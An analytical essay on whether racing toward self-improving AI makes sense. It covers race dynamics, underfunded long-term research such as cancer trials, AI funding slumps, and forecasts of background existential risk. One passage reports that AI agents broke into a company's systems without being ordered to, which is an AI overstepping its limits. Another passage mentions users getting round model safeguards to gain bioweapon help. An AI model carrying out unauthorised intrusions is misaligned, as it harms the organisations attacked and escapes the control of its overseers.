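*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of how rivalry can make a dangerous project look sensible. Suppose the American government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will build one despite a 10% risk of human extinction. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, in order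 to reach human-level AI first.

Katzke and Futerman argue that such a race defeats its own purpose. Its supporters assume that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals would have strong reason to steal the technology or attack the data centres before the project was complete. They could exploit poor security to keep up, as the Soviet Union did with secrets from the Manhattan Project, but if security were perfect they could only attack. An advantage that large would also require extremely rapid progress, which is when developers are most likely to lose control. And if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the machine would have as decisive an advantage over their fellow citizens as over China, which could end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

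The argument is strongest against people who accept its starting assumption. If AI improves armies gradually, a rival has less reason to attack, but governments also have less reason to launch a crash programme. Rivalry therefore increases effort most when that effort is most dangerous.

In the race formula, rivalry can therefore raise both the yearly effort *E* and the transition risk *q*. With a difficulty of 10,000 and a background risk *h* of 1%, doubling the starting effort raises the chance that AI comes first from 29% to 33%. But if the extra haste also raises *q* from 20% to 30%, humanity's chance of coming through safely stays at about 23%.

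Katzke and Futerman think states could avoid the race because each would rather hold back if the other did. In their example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. But the numbers are invented, and this threshold depends heavily on the score for racing alone. If that score is 9, the rival has to be more than 50% likely to hold back. If it is more than 10, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does.

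### Why slow research goes unfunded

The hard branch says that people will abandon seed AI if it takes too long. There are good reasons to expect this of research with distant rewards. Let *V* be the value of a successful project, *s* the share of that value its funder can keep, *i* the funder's required yearly return and *T* the wait in years. If success is certain, the project is worth

*sV* / (1 + *i*)^*T*

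to the funder today. Take a discovery worth $1 trillion to the world, of which a company can keep 20%. At a required return of 10%, the company should pay up to $124 billion for it if the wait is five years, $30 billion if it is 20 years, and $1.7 billion if it is 50. A government that counted the whole benefit and required only 4% a year should pay up to $141 billion even for the 50-year project.

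The share *s* is often small in AI because ideas spread to other companies. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its best-known products on it. This spread makes each company less willing to pay for basic research, but it also lets everyone else build on the results, so it could either slow or speed up total progress.

Governments can wait longer in principle, but elections interrupt their plans. In October 1980, President Carter signed a law that called for a working fusion power plant by about 2000, at an expected cost of $20 billion. He lost the election a month later. Oil prices then fell, and Congress never provided close to the $20 billion.

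### The case of the missing cancer drugs

The research that companies fail to do is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the projects they never started. Budish, Roin and Williams (2013), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, found a way to measure it in cancer medicine. A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug in America usually has to show that patients who take it live longer. The trial can be short if most of the patients are close to death, but it has to run for a very long time if they would probably live another ten years anyway.

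Two trials of prostate cancer treatments published in 2011 show how much longer a government-funded trial can run than a privately funded one. A private company funded a three-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread through the body. The American government's National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had not spread. A patent lasts 20 years and usually starts when a company invents a drug, so an 18-year trial would leave little time to profit from the drug.

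Budish and his co-authors matched data on patients' survival with a register of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011.

| Type of patient or trial | Share of patients alive after five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has returned | very low | over 17,000 |
| Cancer that has spread widely | about 10% | nearly 12,000 |
| Cancer that has not spread | about 70% | just over 6,000 |
| Prevention | does not apply | under 500 |

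The pattern might only mean that early-stage cancers offer fewer scientific opportunities. To test this, Budish and colleagues looked at cancers for which regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that predicts survival. For leukaemia and lymphoma, companies can use blood cell counts, so a trial needn't take longer when patients live longer. Among these cancers, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) adds that between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the more and the less deadly forms of leukaemia and lymphoma, while for other cancers most of the improvement was in the deadlier forms.

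Budish and colleagues compared public and private funding to test whether the shortage of slow trials might simply reflect society's own preference for quick results. Both kinds of funding fell as the expected length of trials rose, but private funding fell significantly more. All six drugs that American regulators had approved for preventing cancer had relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials. The researchers estimated that American cancer patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of long trials, a loss worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year.

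*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, a study of cancer trials in the poorest countries, presents its data as contradicting this result. Companies there mainly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and bowel cancer, and patients with three of those four have a good chance of surviving five years. But this comparison is between different kinds of cancer, and companies have an obvious reason to study the common ones. Budish and colleagues also compared different stages of disease, which is a better test of whether long trials deter companies.

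The cancer result supports part of the race argument's fifth premise. Companies neglect slow research, even when it would save many lives. But nobody knows how much of this neglect comes from impatience and how much from the limited life of patents, and AI companies depend less on patents than drug companies do.

AI research also has plenty of surrogate endpoints, such as test scores and sales. A laboratory can test a new model within days and sell it within months, long before anyone knows whether the work leads to self-sustaining improvement. Great difficulty in reaching that goal would discourage investors mainly if test scores stopped rising or customers stopped caring about them.

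Research on making a superintelligence safe resembles research on preventing cancer. Its main benefit is years away, everybody shares it, and there is no accepted way to measure early on whether a method will work. Markets are therefore likely to neglect safety well before they neglect AI itself.

### Programmes that stopped, and programmes that came back

According to Yudkowsky, the computer scientist John McCarthy said that AI would take about nine scientists of the rank of Einstein, Maxwell or Faraday, plus 0.3 of a Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion at today's prices. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together now spend 0.3 of that, about $10.5 billion, in under five days.

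The project also produced a bomb within three years of its formal start, so slower programmes are better evidence of how long governments will wait.

| Programme | Years | Cost at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | About $2 billion | Weapons programmes that continue today |
| DARPA speech recognition | 1971–1976 | About $15 million | No renewal, then new funding from 1984 |
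| Japan's Fifth Generation project | 1982–1992 | Over ¥50 billion (about $400 million) | Another ten-year computing programme |
| America's Strategic Computing Initiative | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | Deep cuts to AI from 1987 |
| ITER, an international fusion reactor | 2006 to the present | Over €20 billion so far expected | Full operation planned for 2039 |

AI has lost much of its funding twice. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had failed to deliver on its supporters' promises, and the council cut its support for AI research at all but a few universities. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also gave AI less money from the mid-1970s.

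Funding returned about ten years later, largely because of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could reason logically and understand ordinary language. Britain responded with a £350 million computing programme and the United States with the Strategic Computing Initiative. Rivalry between states increased effort, much as Shulman and Armstrong describe, but the rivalry faded by the late 1980s, when the Japanese machines no longer looked threatening.

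Companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by following hand-written rules. The systems were expensive to maintain, and in 1987 the market for the specialized computers that ran them collapsed. New managers at DARPA cut AI funding in the same period. Yudkowsky had this history in mind in 2000 when he called the promise of replacing human experts a minefield that attracted venture capital.

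Research continued on smaller budgets, often under other names such as machine learning. In 2012, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest after training on two graphics cards made for video games. Gamers' purchases had funded the development of the hardware that AI needed, and investors soon returned.

Fusion research has lasted even longer without a product. Governments have paid for it since the early 1950s. Congress cut the American fusion budget by about a third in 1996, and the United States left ITER two years later, before construction began. The other partners continued, and the United States rejoined in 2003. Private companies have since raised billions of dollars for fusion.

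These cases suggest that effort usually shrinks and later returns, with gaps of up to about 25 years. But they are a biased sample, because people write histories of the fields that recovered. Drexler's assemblers, which seemed to Yudkowsky in 1999 to be the most urgent technology in the world, are a counterexample. They have never attracted an industry, and there is little sign that they soon will. Unlike AI, they had no half-finished version that anybody wanted to buy.

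### How hard seed AI would have to be

One unit of difficulty is now a year of work at the 2026 rate of spending. The three cases below assume that research always gets the same share of the money. In the first, spending grows by 60% a year for four years and then by 3% a year, in line with the world economy. In the second, it grows by 60% a year for two years, falls by 90% and stays there for 15 years, then returns to its old peak and grows by 3% a year. In the third, it falls in the same way and never recovers. The percentages are the chance that AI comes first if *h* is 1% a year.

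| Difficulty | No crash | Crash, then recovery | Crash, no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 years, 96% | 18 years, 83% | 28 years, 75% |
| 100 | 15 years, 86% | 42 years, 66% | 380 years, 2% |
| 1,000 | 61 years, 54% | 102 years, 36% | 3,900 years, under 1% |

People would do about 3.3 units of work before the crash, so the crash could delay seed AI only if building it takes more work than that. The AI Futures Project's forecast of superhuman AI researchers by the end of 2027 implies a difficulty of about 1.3 units. If that forecast is right, the money needed to build seed AI is already available.

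The 2023 survey's date of 2047 implies that AI requires about 160 units. In that case, the crash and recovery would delay AI by about 30 years. This is twice the length of the slump because spending would also resume from a lower level than it would otherwise have reached. Humanity's chance of surviving until AI arrived would fall from 81% to 60%.

The last column is probably much too pessimistic, because it ignores the falling price of computing. Suppose a dollar buys twice as much computing every two and a half years, and computing is the only input that matters. Even if spending never recovers, 100 units of work then take about 17 years instead of 380. In practice, researchers' wages don't fall like this, and chips might improve more slowly if their largest customers disappeared. But for impatience to keep seed AI from arriving in time, people would have to stop spending almost completely,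 or computing would have to stop getting cheaper.

Present spending could therefore easily run out before seed AI arrives. A difficulty of ten units and a crash in the next two years would be enough. It is much less likely that humanity would then destroy itself before seed AI arrives, since that also requires a long slump and a high background risk. With *h* at 0.2% and a difficulty of 100, the crash and recovery lower the chance that seed AI comes first only from 97% to 92%.

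### What better coordination could add

If seed AI needs only a few units of work, coordinating to build it faster adds almost nothing, as Clemmensen's Law implies. Coordination could still help people build it more carefully or slow down.

In the harder cases, governments could try to keep research going through a slump, but they couldn't replace the private money. In the example, spending falls by about $2.2 trillion a year, more than twice the American defence budget. A long project can be harder to abandon when several governments share it. ITER survived without the United States, though it has also been slow and expensive.

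Small, long-term grants may be better value. In 2004, when few people took neural networks seriously, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small research group led by Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton and two of his students built the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. A slump in AI would leave many such researchers looking for support, and funding the best of them would cost very little compared with a data centre.

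Governments could also fund safety research, which markets neglect even in a boom. With *h* at 0.2% and a difficulty of 100, preventing the whole 15-year slump would raise humanity's chance of coming through safely by about as much as safety research that cut *q* from 20% to 16%. Nobody knows what that research would cost, but it is unlikely to be trillions of dollars a year. Better early tests of whether a safety method works would also help, because they could give companies a reason to pay for safety research, as blood counts did for leukaemia drugs.

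## How likely humanity is to destroy itself in the meantime

How much a long delay matters depends on the background risk, *h*. The calculations so far have mostly used 0.2% or 1% a year. Most published estimates are lower when they exclude the danger from AI.

The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. More than half of that came from AI, at 1 in 10. He gave engineered pandemics 1 in 30, unforeseen human-made dangers another 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each.

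In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed how the risks had changed. He thought climate risk had fallen, partly because emissions were no longer heading for the worst scenario and scientists had ruled out some of the most extreme climate responses to emissions. He thought nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026. He saw many changes in the risks from pandemics and AI but no clear direction. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed that much.

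### From a century to a year

If the risk is the same every year, a total risk *P* over *N* years implies a yearly risk of

*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*N*).

A one-in-six risk per century is therefore about 0.18% a year. Dividing by 100 gives 0.17%, which is close enough here, but this method understates large risks. A 63% risk per century is about 1% a year, not 0.63%.

The 0.18% includes the risk from AI, which is already in the race argument as the transition risk, *q*. To get through the century, humanity has to survive both AI and everything else. If those risks are independent, its chance of surviving everything else is (5/6) / (9/10), or 92.6%. That leaves a risk of 7.4% per century, or about 0.08% a year.

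Using 0.18% for *h* counts the danger from AI twice, once in *h* and again in *q*. Suppose *q* is 10% and safety work lowers it by 0.1 percentage points a year. A year's delay also adds a risk of *h*(1 − *q*), which is 0.16 points with the wrong value of *h* and 0.07 points with the right one. The right value makes the added risk smaller than the 0.1 points gained by waiting, so in this example people should wait, but the wrong value implies that they should build seed AI at once.

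*h* should include catastrophes involving AI that could happen without seed AI, such as one caused by a virus that terrorists made with a chatbot's help. Ord's 1 in 10 is for AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, so taking it out still leaves this kind of misuse in *h*.

### Killing many people and killing everyone

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected a much larger set of estimates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some on a particular danger and others on existential risk in general. Over four months, they made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant dates it rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

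Participants in the tournament made separate forecasts for catastrophe, in which more than 10% of people die within five years, and extinction, in which fewer than 5,000 people remain. The table gives median forecasts for 2100 from summaries by Hadshar, the Forecasting Research Institute and Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The expert figures for each cause come from specialists in that danger.

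| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% | 16.7% |

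The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone.

In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI. In relative terms, they disagreed most about extinction from engineered pathogens, where their forecasts differed by a factor of 100. Their forecasts of a catastrophe from such pathogens differed by only a factor of four. Taken at face value, the experts' medians imply that one in three of these catastrophes would end humanity, while the superforecasters' medians imply that one in 80 would. But only seven biology experts completed that final survey, so a couple of different answers could have changed their median a lot.

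It is very hard to kill everyone. Forecasters pointed out that a nuclear war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would aim at the Arctic tundra or remote Pacific islands. They disagreed mainly about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that anyone predicting extinction has to explain why rescue, adaptation and recovery would all fail, and not just show that the destruction would be enormous.

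Ord's category is wider than extinction. A war whose few million survivors could never rebuild civilisation would count in his figures but not in the tournament's. The wider category is also the right one for *h*. A lesser catastrophe would delay seed AI but not prevent it. If a war set AI back by 50 years, for example, humanity would face another 50 years of background risk, which at 0.08% a year comes to about 4%.

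The next table shows these totals as yearly rates. The last column is rough because the forecasts for AI and for all causes come from partly different people, and combining medians gives only an approximate result.

| Forecast | Yearly risk, all causes | Yearly risk without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, Ord | 0.18% | 0.08% |
| Extinction, experts | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.013% | 0.008% |
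| Catastrophe, experts | 0.29% | 0.12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.12% | 0.09% |

Excluding AI, the estimates of the risk of extinction or existential catastrophe range from 0.008% to 0.08% a year, far below the 1% used in earlier examples. In the hardest case of the first worked example, seed AI takes 216 years. If the annual risk stays constant, humanity would still have an 84% chance of surviving that long at 0.08% and a 98% chance at 0.008%.

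### Why the forecasters did not converge

Participants had a financial incentive and four months to persuade one another, but hardly anyone's view changed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if people were weighing the evidence carefully, but less so if they were looking for support for their existing beliefs. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where they could soon be proved wrong. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. The same explanation could apply to the sceptics, since nobody could check their distant forecasts either.

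There were also more ordinary reasons. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants complained of hastily written notes, anonymous teammates and replies that took a week. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also unusual in that about 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

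### Newer forecasts of nuclear war

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year. Ten million people are roughly 0.1% of the world's population, so these estimates include much smaller wars than the tournament's forecasts did and are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

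The experts gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance by 2030 and thought it would roughly double the risk of such a war. They thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, and that six fairly modest policies would together halve it. One of these policies was a secure network that leaders of nuclear states could use in a crisis. The experts gave this a 15% chance of being set up, or 25% if somebody spent $500 million on the effort. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together now spend that much on equipment in about six hours. People who fear that humanity will destroy itself before seed AI arrives can therefore work on reducing the risk of war, as well as trying to build AI sooner.

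History is a poor check on any of these numbers. Many tournament forecasters started from the fact that no nuclear war had killed a tenth of humanity in 77 years, and some applied the "rule of three", under which an event that hasn't happened in *n* years could still have a yearly probability as high as about 3/*n*. At that rate, there is a 5% chance that the event wouldn't happen in *n* years. For 77 years the limit is about 4% a year, dozens of times higher than the forecasts.

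Past forecasts are just as hard to test. In a 2005 survey of 79 security experts, the median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years was 20%. No attack occurred, but the median estimate had implied an 80% chance of that outcome.

### Will the risk stay the same?

The superforecasters' estimates imply a risk of nuclear catastrophe of between 0.05% and 0.06% a year, whether the forecast runs to 2030, 2050 or 2100, so they evidently expected that risk to stay about the same. New technologies could add other dangers.

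In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that until physicists had done the research.

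His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

- states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns;
- no reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems when vital national interests are at stake;
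- people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as at least 15% of people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true without any existential catastrophe. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

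The risk can rise steeply as more people become able to make a civilisation-destroying weapon, even if people become no more violent. Suppose that one person in ten million would use such a weapon in any given year if they could make one. If 10,000 people know how, the yearly chance that somebody uses one is 0.1%. If a million know how, the chance is about 10%, and if 100 million do, somebody will almost certainly use one within the year.

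Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls cheap and easy methods of this kind "recipes for ruin". He thinks people will probably discover some if research continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would lead to their discovery sooner. Whether a method is ruinous can depend on what people invented before it. For example, a missile shield would have very different effects if it were built before long-range missiles spread rather than after. Nielsen doesn't offer a detailed proof, and he suspects that people's views depend on their training, because physicists and chemists have a sense of how much power may be hidden in matter and most economists don't.

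Some economists expect the risk to fall eventually. In the model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, richer people gain less from extra consumption but have at least as much to lose by dying, so they give up more consumption for safety. If an extra 1% of income becomes worth half as much to people each time income doubles, a society eight times as rich would give up at least eight times as large a share of its income for the same small cut in risk. The yearly risk may follow what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising while dangerous technology outpaces spending on safety, then falling as that spending catches up.

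*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth can reduce the total risk even if it makes each year more dangerous, because society sooner becomes rich enough to put safety first. For example, an annual risk of 0.2% adds up to 18% over a century, while an annual risk of 0.3% adds up to only 14% over 50 years. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that stagnation isn't safe once a dangerous technology exists. The growth rate that minimises the total risk is therefore usually above zero.

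The model has exceptions. Faster growth can increase the risk if governments fail badly enough or if rapid change is itself dangerous. In Aschenbrenner's original version, catastrophe may also be unavoidable if the risk rises quickly with the size of the economy while research becomes much harder. A comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. The AI race seems to fit that objection better than the model, since some of the richest companies in history are pressing ahead with a technology their leaders have called a huge danger.

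The next table shows how much the direction matters. It starts from 0.08% a year and gives the chance that AI comes first for each of the three waiting times in the first worked example.

| Yearly risk | AI takes 36 years | AI takes 124 years | AI takes 216 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 30 years | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Stays the same | 97% | 91% | 84% |
| Doubles every 30 years | 96% | 56% | under 1% |

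The trend in yearly risk hardly matters if AI takes only a few decades, but if it takes two centuries, the trend largely determines the total risk and today's level is a poor guide. The case for fearing that seed AI is very hard to build therefore depends mostly on something like the vulnerable world hypothesis, and even then the danger must keep growing for a very long time. In the last row, the yearly risk reaches 12% by the end.

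### How present AI changes the other risks

AI that can't yet improve itself may already be changing the background risk, *h*. The calculations so far have treated that risk as separate from the arrival of seed AI.

The clearest evidence is a 2025 survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants didn't expect that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

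The true risk may not be 1.5%, because a written test leaves out the manual skill that laboratory work requires, and the experts might have answered differently if they had known how soon a model would pass. They also expected safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. In another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, they put the risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Model restrictions are much harder to maintain on openly released models, which anyone can modify.

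An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is very far from extinction. If Ord's estimate of about 0.034% a year for engineered pandemics and the survey's 0.3% were both right, about one in nine such epidemics would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. That seems far too many, unless the danger grows later in the century. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction implies about one in 2,300.

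Suppose nevertheless that Ord is right, and that the worst pandemics become more likely in the same proportion as the smaller ones. A fivefold rise in that part of the risk would raise *h* from 0.08% to about 0.21% a year. With the safeguards, *h* would be only about 0.09%. Over a 36-year wait, the safeguards would cut the total risk from about 7% to 3%. Without them, seed AI would have to arrive in 15 years to keep the total risk that low.

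Evidence about computer attacks is harder to turn into a value of *h*. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which showed that AI can carry out intrusions nobody ordered. But nobody died, and there are many steps between breaking into a company and ending civilisation. Nielsen's list of routes to catastrophe includes attacks on power grids, supply chains and the systems that control nuclear weapons. An attack on nuclear control systems could add to nuclear risk, but the estimates already include that risk, so listing such attacks as a separate danger would count it twice.

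AI can help defenders as well. Ord notes that biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when he wrote his book, and that DeepMind's AlphaFold program has since predicted 200 million. Such knowledge can help people design medicines, but some of it can also help them design weapons. He is more enthusiastic about technologies that mainly help defenders, such as cleaner indoor air and routine genetic sequencing of waste water. Neither requires superintelligence, and the sequencing could detect an unknown germ before anyone noticed symptoms.

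Faster AI progress therefore shortens the wait for seed AI but may also make each year of waiting more dangerous. If it halves the wait and doubles *h*, the total risk stays the same.

### How much weight the estimates can bear

All these figures are judgements, and they can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. The wording probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but nobody knows how much less. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Ord meant his figures to show the right order of magnitude and warned readers not to take them as objective or precise.

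Accurate short-term forecasts don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then, and the experts had given it 8.6%. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and that forecasters' accuracy was almost unrelated to how likely they thought extinction was. Most individual forecasters did worse than a simple rule that nothing would change, but that rule would also score very well on extinction questions in every year before an extinction happened.

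If *q* is 20% and no careless rival is close behind, waiting another year makes sense when that year's safety work would lower *q* by more than 0.006 percentage points at the superforecasters' rate, 0.06 at Ord's rate without AI, or 0.17 if AI has made pandemics five times as likely. Someone who expects safety work to lower *q* by 0.5 points a year should therefore wait on any of these estimates, and doesn't need a precise figure for the yearly risk from other causes. If they expect only 0.05 points, they would wait at the superforecasters' rate but build at once at either of the others.
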